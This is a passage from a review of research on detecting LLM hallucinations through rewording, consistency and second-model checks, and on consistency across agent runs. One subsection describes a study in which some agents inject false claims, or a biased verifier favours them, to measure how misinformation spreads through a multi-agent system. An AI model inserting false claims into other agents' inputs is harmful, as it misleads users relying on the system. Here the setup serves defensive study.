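The near-perfect scores come from an unusually easy design. Every number in the first test was prime, so the right answer was always "yes" and the false answer always "no". A model that said "yes" to every reworded question, whatever the number, would have made the detector look just as good. The senator questions, which asked whether a state had ever had a senator from a given university, also had only one right answer, "no". The results on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and on NQ-Open are a better guide. Annotators labelled 250 real answers from each of these datasets, and rewording improved the AUROC by about 0.07.

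The second model helped on HotpotQA but not on NQ-Open, and it made detection worse on the senator questions, many of which it refused to answer. In the formula above, a second model can only raise the score, so this drop at a fixed threshold suggests the experiments rescaled the total. Rewording also helped with GPT-4, though less on the senator questions, where it caught 61.6% of false answers compared with 18.4% for resampling. The benefit levelled off after about five rewordings. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the gains may differ in size for current ones.

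### Testing an answer against its negation

A model that accepts a statement should reject its negation. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes MetaQA, a method that uses this rule to check answers. In software testing, a metamorphic relation is a known relation between the outputs for related inputs. It lets a tester find errors without knowing the correct output.

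MetaQA rewords the answer rather than the question. The model gives a short answer, then writes several restatements and several negations of it. It then judges in separate prompts whether each one is true. A rejected restatement or an accepted negation scores 1, "not sure" scores 0.5 and the expected verdict scores 0. MetaQA flags the answer if the average score is at least 0.5.

In one example, a model said that humans typically use about 10% of their brains, which is a common myth. It repeated the claim when asked again, and SelfCheckGPT gave it a suspicion score of only 0.2. But the model rejected restatements of the claim when asked to judge them, and MetaQA's score was 0.75. The example also shows a weakness of MetaQA, because one of the supposed negations was that 90% of the brain is typically unused, which repeats the myth. The model correctly rejected this sentence, but MetaQA counted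 the rejection as support for the original answer.

Yang and colleagues tested four models on 1,582 questions from three datasets and counted factually wrong answers as hallucinations. With GPT-4o, MetaQA caught 50% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 31% for SelfCheckGPT. Of the answers each method flagged, 70% were wrong for MetaQA and 63% for SelfCheckGPT. The comparison probably understates what resampling can do, because the samples would have varied less than at the temperature of 1.0 that Manakul and colleagues used. The paper gives 0.1 as the temperature for all experiments and 0.5 as the best setting for SelfCheckGPT. SelfCheckGPT was also the only baseline, so the test does not show how much of the gain comes from rewording and how much from asking the model to judge its own answer.

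*UHP Detection* (Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) applies negation to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. For the question "Is there a cat in the image?", a language model writes the statements "There is a cat in the image" and "There is no cat in the image". The vision-language model judges paraphrases of both statements against the original image, and the statements themselves against ten slightly altered copies of it, which produces four groups of verdicts. A small trained classifier uses 14 measures of agreement within and between the groups to predict whether the original yes-or-no answer was wrong.

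For Qwen2.5-VL on the AMBER benchmark, the AUROC was 0.735 with only the affirmative statements, 0.790 with only the negated ones and 0.845 with both. Using both can reveal a model that agrees with whatever it reads. InstructBLIP, another model tested, was often wrong when its verdicts on the affirmative statements matched its original answer but its verdicts on the negations did not. If the original answer was "yes", this pattern means the model accepted both a statement and its denial.

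The method needs a classifier trained on labelled examples, and the classifier does not always transfer well to other benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-VL, the AUROC on a second benchmark, PhD, was 0.791 when the classifier had trained on PhD and 0.678 when it had trained on AMBER. For InstructBLIP, the AUROC on PhD was only 0.605, even when the classifier had trained on PhD.

### How often answers depend on the prompt

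Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, measured this instability across whole benchmarks. A benchmark shows *prompt multiplicity* for a model if different prompts with similar overall accuracy lead to different answers on individual questions. The paper uses two measures:

- *Ambiguity* is the share of questions for which at least two prompts lead to different answers.
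- *Self-consistency* is the probability, for a single question, that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer.

A question is *prompt-agnostic* for a model if its self-consistency is at least 0.8, and *prompt-sensitive* otherwise. It takes much less disagreement for a question to count as ambiguous than as prompt-sensitive. If a model chooses A under 19 of 20 prompts and B under the other, the question is ambiguous, but its self-consistency is about 0.9, so it is still prompt-agnostic. With 20 prompts, a question stays prompt-agnostic if two answers differ from the rest, but not if three do.

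Ganesh and colleagues use these categories to separate persistent errors, which are prompt-agnostic and wrong, from what they call randomness. Randomness includes every prompt-sensitive answer, even a correct one, because another prompt could easily have produced a wrong answer. They illustrate the difference with a question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Two versions of Llama 3 8B gave the same wrong answer to the standard prompt. When the order of the options changed, the base model switched between drugs, while the instruction-tuned version kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy.

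The study covered 16 open models and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows results for three benchmarks and six of the larger models.

| Benchmark | What changed in the prompt | Prompts | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Order of six example questions | 50 | 17–23% |
| Wiki-FACTOR (facts from Wikipedia) | Wording, through automatic paraphrasing | 10 | 37–47% |
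| Med-HALT (medical questions) | Order of the answer options | 20 | 31–61% |

On Med-HALT, five of the six models changed their answer on at least half of the questions. Their overall accuracy had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in ambiguity, which was 61% for Llama 2 13B Chat and 31% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, although both were right about 35% of the time.

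The study's headline finding, the Med-HALT result, concerns the order of the options, not the wording of the question. Of the three benchmarks in the table, only Wiki-FACTOR involved rewording, and the team did not check whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning.

The type of error also depended on the benchmark. Most errors on TruthfulQA were persistent, which is unsurprising for a benchmark about popular myths. Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up a bus seat during the civil rights movement, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. Errors on Med-HALT were far more random, and Wiki-FACTOR had a mixture of persistent and random errors.

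Giving the models passages from Wikipedia made more answers consistently correct, but made some persistent errors depend on how the question was worded. Different wordings often retrieved different documents, especially for questions with unstable answers. An agent that writes its own search queries could have the same problem, so its answers might disagree because its searches returned different results rather than because the model was guessing.

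### Whether detectors track consistency or correctness

Ganesh and colleagues also tested whether four hallucination scores vary with an answer's correctness or with its sensitivity to the prompt. The scores were the perplexity of the chosen answer (a measure of how unlikely the text is under the model), the entropy over the answer options, a measure based on the model's internal representations, and the probability the model assigns to "yes" when asked if its answer is correct. For each of the 16 models, they compared the average scores of correct and incorrect answers, then those of prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive answers. They used a Wilcoxon test to check whether each difference was reliable across the models.

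The scores distinguished consistent from inconsistent answers at the 5% significance level in 11 of the 12 combinations of score and benchmark, but distinguished correct from incorrect answers in only six. None of the four scores distinguished correct from incorrect answers on TruthfulQA, where most errors were persistent.

The paper concludes that detectors "detect consistency, not correctness". This is too strong, since half of the tests for correctness were also significant. The tests compared averages, so they do not show how well a score would classify individual answers. The result fits the expectation that semantic entropy would miss persistent errors, but does not test it directly, because none of the four scores compares repeated samples.

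### False alarms and missed errors

A rewording check can fail because the new question has a different meaning. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, used DeepSeek-V3 to judge how often several models preserved the meaning of TruthfulQA questions when paraphrasing them. DeepSeek-V3 preserved the meaning 96.4% of the time, though it was judging its own paraphrases, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B did so 64.7% of the time. At a rate of 96.4%, about 31% of sets of ten paraphrases would contain at least one question with a changed meaning, if the errors were independent. Qwen3-8B reached 98.7%, but its paraphrases were much closer to the original wording, which makes them a weaker test.

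Suppose a model correctly answers "Warsaw" when asked where Marie Curie was born, and the check uses three rewordings:

| Reworded question | Answer | Matches "born in Warsaw"? |
|---|---|---|
| "In which city was Marie Curie born?" | Warsaw | Yes |
| "Where did Marie Curie come from?" | Poland | No |
| "What was Marie Curie's home city?" | Paris | No |

The score is 2/3, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag the answer even though it is correct. The model made no mistake on the rewordings either, because "come from" allows a less specific answer and "home city" can refer to the place where Curie spent most of her adult life. The answer would have passed a check that only resampled the original question. SAC3's equivalence check should remove such rewordings, but only if the language model doing the checking detects the difference in meaning.

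Faithful paraphrases can also cause false alarms. Yu and colleagues trained small models to paraphrase questions in ways that kept their meaning but made other models fail. Across three datasets, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to at least one of five such paraphrases for 12% to 26% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. With a single paraphrase, the range was 4.5% to 10%. For DeepSeek-V3, it was 39% to 61% with five paraphrases. The paraphrases were designed to cause errors, so ordinary rewordings should cause fewer. Still, a check that rejected an answer after any disagreement would discard many correct ones. An average with a threshold of 0.5 would discard fewer, because at least three of the five answers would have to differ.

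Some apparent instability comes from how a study scores answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and answer format but not the task. For multiple-choice questions, they first used a common method that ignores the model's written reply and takes the option the model gives the highest probability. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When an LLM judge scored the written replies instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Ganesh and colleagues also chose answers by probability, so their figures may overstate how often the models' written answers would change.

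Hua and colleagues also asked people to grade the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either correct under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. The share was 88% on SimpleQA and 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions. This measures only whether correctness changes, so 12 different wrong dates for someone's birthday would count as perfect agreement, even though a consistency check would flag them.

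Rewording also misses errors that come from a false premise. If a user asks "Why did Marie Curie refuse her Nobel Prize?", a faithful paraphrase must also assume that she refused it, when in fact she accepted both of her Nobel Prizes. A model that accepts the premise may give the same invented reason under every wording. A separate question, "Did Marie Curie ever refuse a Nobel Prize?", gives the model a chance to reject the premise. A check that only generates paraphrases would not include this question, because it is logically related to the original but not equivalent.

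## Wrong answers that the model repeats every time

Even without a false premise, a model may give the same wrong answer every time, and a consistency check then rates that answer as highly reliable. Earlier work on consistency checks acknowledged this limit but did not measure it. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often these self-consistent errors occur and how well four types of detector find them.

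### How common these errors are

In their procedure, the model first answers at temperature 0 and then gives 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. An NLI classifier checks whether all 16 answers entail each other. If they do, a wrong first answer is a self-consistent error. If they don't, it is an inconsistent error. Suppose a model names London as the birthplace of Thomas Averill, who was born in Carlisle. A single "Derby" among the 15 later answers would make the error inconsistent.

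The result therefore depends partly on the settings. If a model gives London a probability of 80% and one other town 20% at temperature 1, London's probability rises to about 94% at temperature 0.5. The chance that all 15 samples name London then rises from about 4% to 40%. A study that sampled at temperature 1 would count fewer self-consistent errors than one that sampled at 0.5.

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a science dataset. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly, so the self-consistent share of errors grows with model size. For example, if a small model makes 100 errors and a larger one makes 40, and 20 are self-consistent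 in each case, the share rises from 20% to 50%.

All nine models are small or old by current standards. The closest figures for leading models come from the SimpleQA experiment, where about a third to two thirds of each model's wrong answers matched one further answer. Two matching answers are much weaker evidence of a stable error than 16, so these shares can't be compared directly with the counts above.

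### What they do to a detector's score

To compare detectors, the team built separate test sets for the two kinds of error, with equal numbers of errors and the same number of correct answers. They used four models and left out refusals, so the study measured wrong answers to factual questions, not failed tasks. An LLM judge marked the answers and disagreed with a human reviewer on one of 300.

One detector was a *probe*, a small neural network trained on labelled answers to predict errors from the model's hidden states. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B.

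| Detector | SciQ, inconsistent | SciQ, self-consistent | TriviaQA, inconsistent | TriviaQA, self-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

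Across the four models and two datasets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. Suppose every such error has an entropy of 0, and so does a share q of the correct answers. AUROC counts a tie as half a win, so it equals q/2. If 92% of correct answers had zero entropy, it would be 0.46. A result below 0.5 means that some correct answers vary a little and so have higher entropy than the errors.

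The drop in the other rows is more informative because those methods do not compare samples. Self-consistent errors were harder to tell from correct answers than other errors were, even for a probe with access to the model's hidden states.

A single overall AUROC hides this difference because it averages the AUROCs for the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is, as long as both are compared with the same correct answers. If, for illustration, 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors on SciQ were self-consistent, the overall AUROC would be 0.7 × 0.882 + 0.3 × 0.461, or about 0.76. The detector would be very good on 70% of the errors and useless on the rest, yet its overall score would look fairly good. If half the errors were self-consistent, the overall AUROC would fall to 0.67.

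Changing the threshold does not solve the problem. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong, and on 12 of those it gives the same wrong answer in every sample. Even a check that removed the other 28 errors and no correct answers would leave 72 answers, 12 of them (17%) wrong. Catching those 12 would require rejecting unanimous answers, which would also discard most of the correct ones.

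The share of hallucinations that a model repeats across samples varies with the model and the definition of repetition. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B gave identical outputs in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan and colleagues, 2026) reports a share of 59% to 77% for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but that study drew only three samples and required only two to agree.

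Darshan and colleagues also repeated the comparison of detectors with four models and three datasets. They counted a question as an error only if none of the three answers was right. One model, asked three times which sport Masahito Noto plays, said baseball each time, although he is a footballer. Disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 on errors that varied and 0.34 to 0.55 on errors that repeated.

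The team warns that this gap is partly circular, because agreement both defines the two groups and supplies the score. They therefore kept the same groups but measured how much the wording of the full responses differed. The gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.13–0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. This measure still compares the same samples, so some circularity remains.

Two of the models were diffusion models, which start with masked text and fill it in over many steps. A stricter test on these models used one sample at a time and gave a classifier only the step at which each token settled and the model's confidence in it. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors. It did better on errors that varied between samples in all six tests, though the difference was statistically significant in only four. Repeated errors are therefore harder to detect,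 but they leave some trace in how a model generates an answer.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model can make a confident error even when it is able to give the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for these cases in three steps:

1. They asked a question plainly, once at temperature 0 and five times at 0.5, and kept it if the model was consistently right.
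2. They asked it again after a short introduction and kept the wrong answers. In one version, the introduction was a request for help with a school project, written in the voice of a child. In another, it described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test.
3. They measured the model's certainty in each wrong answer, using the probability of its first token, the gap between the two likeliest tokens, or semantic entropy. An error counted as certain if it passed the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

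On questions the model can answer, between 10% and 40% of its wrong answers passed, depending on the model, dataset and measure. Gemma 2 27B was about as certain of its errors as the 9B version, or slightly more so.

The errors also recurred on the same questions. When the team measured certainty by token probability, 27% of the TriviaQA questions that Llama 3.1 8B got confidently wrong under at least one of the two introductions were confidently wrong under both. For randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size, the figure was about 4%. When the team used certainty to decide which answers to withhold, the score based on variety among samples let through the most errors.

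Asking the question again without the introduction could catch some of these errors, because the models answered the plain question correctly and the two answers would differ. Resampling the full prompt would give the same wrong answer, and so would a paraphrase that kept the introduction. This matters for agents because their prompts usually contain much more surrounding text than these introductions.

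In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models had the right answers stored in these cases. They steered the models towards correct answers by adjusting their internal activations, which should help only if the models have the knowledge. Steering reduced hallucinations by up to 22% on questions the model could answer and by less than 8% on the others. The models made confident errors despite knowing the answer at rates of 9% to 43%, close to the earlier range. Probes trained specifically on these errors improved on general-purpose methods by only 1% to 5%.

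### Possible causes

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced by later training. They did not test either explanation.

The first explanation, that models learn common misconceptions from their training data, is plausible because any large body of text contains errors and half-truths, as Kalai and colleagues note. But common misconceptions should affect many models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is evidence against shared misconceptions as the main cause, but it isn't strong, because the Llama model is five times larger and may answer more of the questions correctly.

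A model may also repeat a wrong answer because general cues lead it to the same guess each time. In the Noto example, there is no popular myth that he plays baseball. The model may have had no information about him and guessed baseball every time because his name is Japanese and the sport is popular in Japan.

Later training seems to make models more confident in their hallucinations. In the tests by Simhi and colleagues, about 20% of the base Mistral model's hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9. The Llama and Gemma models showed a similar pattern. These results agree with the loss of calibration that OpenAI measured in GPT-4. However, the base models also made confident errors, so later training cannot be the only cause of them.

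Instruction tuning alone does not determine how many errors are repeated. All four models in the study by Darshan and colleagues were instruction-tuned, yet repeated errors made up 16% to 30% of the total for Dream, one of the diffusion models, and 59% to 77% for the other three. A direct test would count self-consistent errors in the same model before and after each stage of training, which the studies discussed here did not do.

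### Consulting a second model

Because of the small overlap between Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 70B, Tan and colleagues used a second model as a verifier. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe estimates the chance of an error from the verifier's hidden states. The final score is (1 − λ) × s₁ + λ × s₂, where s₁ comes from a probe on the answering model, s₂ from the probe on the verifier, and λ is the weight that worked best on separate validation data.

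For Llama 3.1 8B, with Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent SciQ errors from 0.79 to 0.87. With probes trained on TriviaQA instead, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.83. The team also tried four verifiers for answers from Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Verifier | Best weight on the verifier (λ) | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.836 |
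| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 |

At each size, the verifier from a different family did slightly better, but size made more difference. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the larger models' greater factual knowledge rather than different blind spots. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight was 1, so the answering model's hidden states added nothing. A user could apply that version to a commercial model that returns only text, provided the verifier is open and there are labelled answers for training the probe.

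A simpler approach is to sample answers from both models and pool them. Suppose one model names London in all ten samples and another names Carlisle in all ten. Each model's semantic entropy is 0, but the entropy of the 20 pooled answers is ln 2, or about 0.69. The higher entropy shows that the models disagree, but not which one is right. If the second model is wrong, pooling wrongly flags the first model's correct answer as a hallucination.

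Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested a method closely related to pooling in *Verify when Uncertain*. They drew ten samples from each of two models at temperature 1, then measured disagreement among the first model's answers and between the two models' answers. They used a weighted average of the two measures as the final score.

They first trained a neural network to predict errors from the similarities between one model's samples, to estimate how well a detector could work with those samples alone. The best existing score for each model and dataset performed nearly as well as the network, so a better formula applied to the same samples would add little. The network improved clearly when it also received the similarities between the two models' answers, even when the second model was weaker than the first. The simple weighted average did almost as well as the network.

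Running a large second model on every question is expensive, so Xue and colleagues also proposed consulting it only in doubtful cases:

1. If the first model's answers disagree very little, accept its answer.
2. If they disagree a lot, flag it.
3. If the disagreement is in between, sample the second model and decide by how well its answers match the first model's.

This saves computation but handles self-consistent errors badly. When a model repeats the same wrong answer, its disagreement score is near 0, so the system accepts the answer at step 1 without calling the second model.

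With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the largest gains in AUROC averaged 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. The system had to consult the second model on 72% to 87% of questions to keep 95% of the gain, so part of the benefit may come from checking answers that looked reliable, but the averages do not separate repeated errors from varying ones. A system meant to catch repeated errors should send unanimous answers to the second model, since varied answers are already suspect. This would avoid fewer calls to the second model, because most correct answers are unanimous too.

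### Getting more information from one model

Ma and colleagues compute a score called semantic energy from logits instead of probabilities. The score is meant to rank answers on which every sample agrees. They report that in some datasets, nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong.

A model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so logits of 12 and 9 give the same result as logits of 4 and 1, about 95% and 5%. This discards the absolute size of the logits, which earlier research found tend to be larger for inputs that resemble the training data. Semantic energy keeps this information by averaging the negative logits of the tokens in each answer, then averaging over the answers. Lower energy suggests a more reliable answer, and in the example, choosing the first token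 contributes −12 in one case and −4 in the other.

When all the sampled answers agreed, semantic energy predicted errors weakly but better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 across two models and two datasets. The AUROC of semantic entropy in these cases is 0.50 by definition.

Li and colleagues instead retrained the model on varied phrasings of correct answers, so that its wrong answers would vary more. Their second version used preference training, in which the preferred response was a list of varied phrasings and the rejected one was a list of near-copies. Both versions teach the model to vary its wording without changing its facts. They hoped that a model trained this way would give answers with the same meaning when it knows the answer, but with different meanings when it is guessing.

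The results partly support this. Entropy rose for all answers after training on several phrasings, but it rose more for hallucinations. At the threshold that passes 80% of correct answers, 19.0% of the wrong answers on NQ-Open still passed after retraining, compared with 33.7% before. On SQuAD, the share was 22.4%, down from 30.3%. These figures include errors that varied a little as well as those that never varied.

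When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models in the ordinary way, without the varied phrasings, they still got about half of the improvement. Averaged over three models and three datasets, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.71 before any retraining, 0.74 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.75 after either of the two new methods and 0.76 after both together. Combining the two methods reduced accuracy on TriviaQA by 5 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model.

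### When models share errors

Agreement between models is strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose three models each get 10% of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on 0.1% of questions. If half of each model's errors came from myths that all three had learned, they would all be wrong on at least 5%, usually with the same answer.

Models are likely to share an error if they learned it from the same text, belong to the same family, or read the same faulty document. Two wrong guesses are also more likely to match when a question has few plausible answers. The available comparisons suggest that many errors are not shared. Darshan and colleagues found 347 questions that both diffusion models got wrong. Both models repeated an error on only 67 of them, and the two models' errors may have differed. Simhi and colleagues found that different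 models fail on different facts, even among facts they all know. But these studies used general trivia questions, and models probably share more errors on questions about popular myths.

When agents exchange messages, one agent's answer can cause another's. If an agent reads another's claim that Averill came from London and then answers "London", its answer adds little or no evidence. After the claim has passed through several agents, a user may see six matching answers that all depend on a single guess.

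In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) studied this with six agents running GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The agents answered 1,317 questions from TruthfulQA and TriviaQA over five rounds. After the first round, each agent could read answers from its neighbours in the previous round. The main measure was an amplification factor, the rate of false claims in the last round divided by the rate in the first.

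| Condition | Amplification factor | Rate of false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.94 | 1.8% |
| Two agents insert matching false claims | 1.12 | 9.7% |
| One agent inserts false claims in the first round | 1.28 | 12.8% |
| The system that verifies claims favours false ones | 1.45 | 16.4% |

False claims became slightly rarer in normal runs, so discussion alone did not make the agents less accurate. False claims spread only when someone interfered with the system. Under attack, the amplification factor also depended on how the agents were connected. It was 1.18 when they formed a ring, 1.37 when every agent could read every other, and 1.45 when a few agents acted as hubs.

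Under attack, the entropy of the agents' answers was 0.28 to 0.70, compared with 0.17 in normal runs, so on average it still gave some warning. But the agents may have all settled on the same false claim for some questions, which an average would not show. These results come from a single preprint, and other groups would need to repeat the experiment before anyone could rely on the exact figures.

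A consistency check on a multi-agent system should compare the answers that agents give before they read each other's messages. Even then, six agents that share three underlying models do not give six independent answers, because two agents that use the same model are likely to make the same self-consistent errors.

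## Comparing several runs of the same agent

An agent's final answer can depend on a guess it made several steps earlier, so checking for hallucinations requires running the agent several times from the beginning and comparing the complete runs. Besides the final answers, the comparison can cover the order in which the agent used its tools, the arguments it gave them, the number of steps, and the point where the runs first diverged.

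### Measures of agreement

Suppose a user asks an agent five times what Thomas Averill's father did for a living. Averill came from Carlisle, and his father was a mason. The agent has one tool that searches a town's baptism registers and another that opens an entry.

| Run | Tool calls, in order | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search Derby; open the Derby entry | Weaver |
| 2 | Search Derby; open the Derby entry | Weaver |
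| 3 | Search Carlisle; open the Carlisle entry | Mason |
| 4 | Search Derby; search Nottingham; open the Derby entry | Weaver |
| 5 | Search Leeds; search Carlisle; open the Carlisle entry | Mason |

The usual measures give very different impressions of these runs:

| What is compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Share of runs that give the most common answer | 0.60 |
| Paths | Number of distinct sequences of tool names | 2 |
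| Paths with arguments | Number of distinct sequences of complete calls | 4 |
| Order of tools | Tool sequence similarity | 0.80 |
| Mix of tools | One minus the average divergence | 0.99 |
| Arguments | Argument consistency | 0.19 |
| Number of steps | Standard deviation divided by the mean | 20% |
| First divergence | Earliest step at which any two runs differ | Step 1 |

The formulas for tool sequence similarity and argument consistency come from *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026). Tool sequence similarity is based on the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run's list of tool names into another's. The similarity of two runs is 1 minus the ratio of this number to the length of the longer list, and the final score is the average over all pairs. Runs 1 to 3 search once and then open an entry, while runs 4 and 5 search twice before opening one. Four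 of the ten pairs therefore match exactly. The other six differ by one call out of three and score 2/3 each, so the average is 0.80.

Argument consistency compares the calls that two runs make at the same step. It divides the number of argument values they share by the number of distinct values in the two calls together. Each call in the example has only one argument, so every comparison scores 1 or 0. There are ten comparisons at step 1, ten at step 2 and one at step 3, and four of the 21 match. Run 4 opens the same Derby entry as runs 1 and 2, but one step later, so those calls don't count as a match.

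Comparing the mix of tools ignores the order in which they are used. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compare how often each type of action occurs in each run, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. All five runs consist of searching and opening in similar proportions, so the score is almost perfect.

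The runs differ at step 1 on where Averill came from, and that difference determines the answer. Comparing only tool names makes the agent look stable and shows no difference until step 2. A check on this task would have to compare arguments or final answers.

### Agreement and repeated success

The most common answer in the example is wrong. Unlike agreement, success can only be measured if we know which answers are correct. *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, introduced the best-known measure of repeated success, *pass^k*. It is the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate for one task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes.

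Two of the five Averill runs succeeded, so pass^1 is 0.4. Only one of the ten pairs of runs contains two successes, so pass^2 is 0.1. With only two successes, pass^3 is 0. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It rises with k, and here pass@2 is 0.7.

On *τ-bench*, GPT-4o solved 60% of tasks in a single run but only 25% in all eight runs. With a 60% chance on every task, it would have solved less than 2% of them all eight times, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, separates consistency from ability by dividing pass^3 (the success rate for three out of three runs) by pass@1 (the rate for one run). This ratio is 1 for an agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and 0.36 for one with a 60% chance on every task.

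All these measures need an answer key or a test of the final result, so they suit evaluating an agent before deployment. A user with a new question has neither and can only measure agreement. If all five runs had given the wrong answer "weaver", agreement would be 1 but pass^k would be 0 for every k.

Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction with a score called outcome consistency. For a task with success rate p, the score is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. The Averill runs score 0.04. The team ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Even the newest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had only modest outcome consistency. They set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it, so much of the variation came from sources such as rounding errors and changing server load.

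A stable average can hide this variation, as it did when Ganesh and colleagues changed the prompt. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a scientific simulator, one setup's answers to 59% of questions switched between right and wrong across repeated runs, while its overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 5.5 percentage points.

### Disagreement as a warning

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether disagreement predicts errors. The agent had tools to search for document titles by keyword, retrieve a document and submit its final answer. It answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, each of which came with two relevant paragraphs and eight distracting ones. Mehta ran four models ten times on every question at temperature 0.7, or 8,000 runs in total. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer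 or the reference answer contained it. The study therefore measured wrong answers of any kind, without separating invented facts from misread paragraphs.

The models took 2.3 to 4.2 distinct paths per question on average. In the table, "few paths" means at most two distinct paths in ten runs, and "many paths" means at least four.

| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Few paths | Many paths | AUROC | Accuracy when three runs agree | Coverage |
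|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 | 73.4% | 64.7% |

The AUROC measures how well disagreement identified questions on which the majority answer was wrong. Mehta reports the best measure for each model, chosen after seeing the results, so these figures are probably slightly optimistic. For three of the models, the best measure was the entropy of the final answers. It applies the idea of semantic entropy to an agent's answers and does not use the record of actions.

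The last two columns show what happens if the agent answers only when three runs give the same answer. Out of 100 questions, a single run of Claude gets about 81 right and 19 wrong. With this check, Claude gives 54 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and leaves the other 38 questions unanswered. The check removes more than half of the errors but also a third of the correct answers.

The check hardly helped Gemini. About 17 of its 28 wrong answers per 100 questions still passed, because its runs often agreed on the wrong answer. Gemini took at most two paths on 122 of the 200 questions, and its accuracy on those was 86.5%. Selecting questions by path would therefore have worked much better for Gemini than selecting them by answer, at similar coverage, but it would have required ten runs rather than three. For Llama, selecting by answer worked better. Only 61 questions had few paths, and Llama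 was less accurate on them than on the larger group where three answers agreed.

Taking a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Mehta attributes this to early mistakes that commit an agent to a wrong path. If most runs make the same mistake, voting does not correct it. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, the runs took at most two different paths and the majority answer was wrong. These cases made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, which may explain why Llama gained the most from voting.

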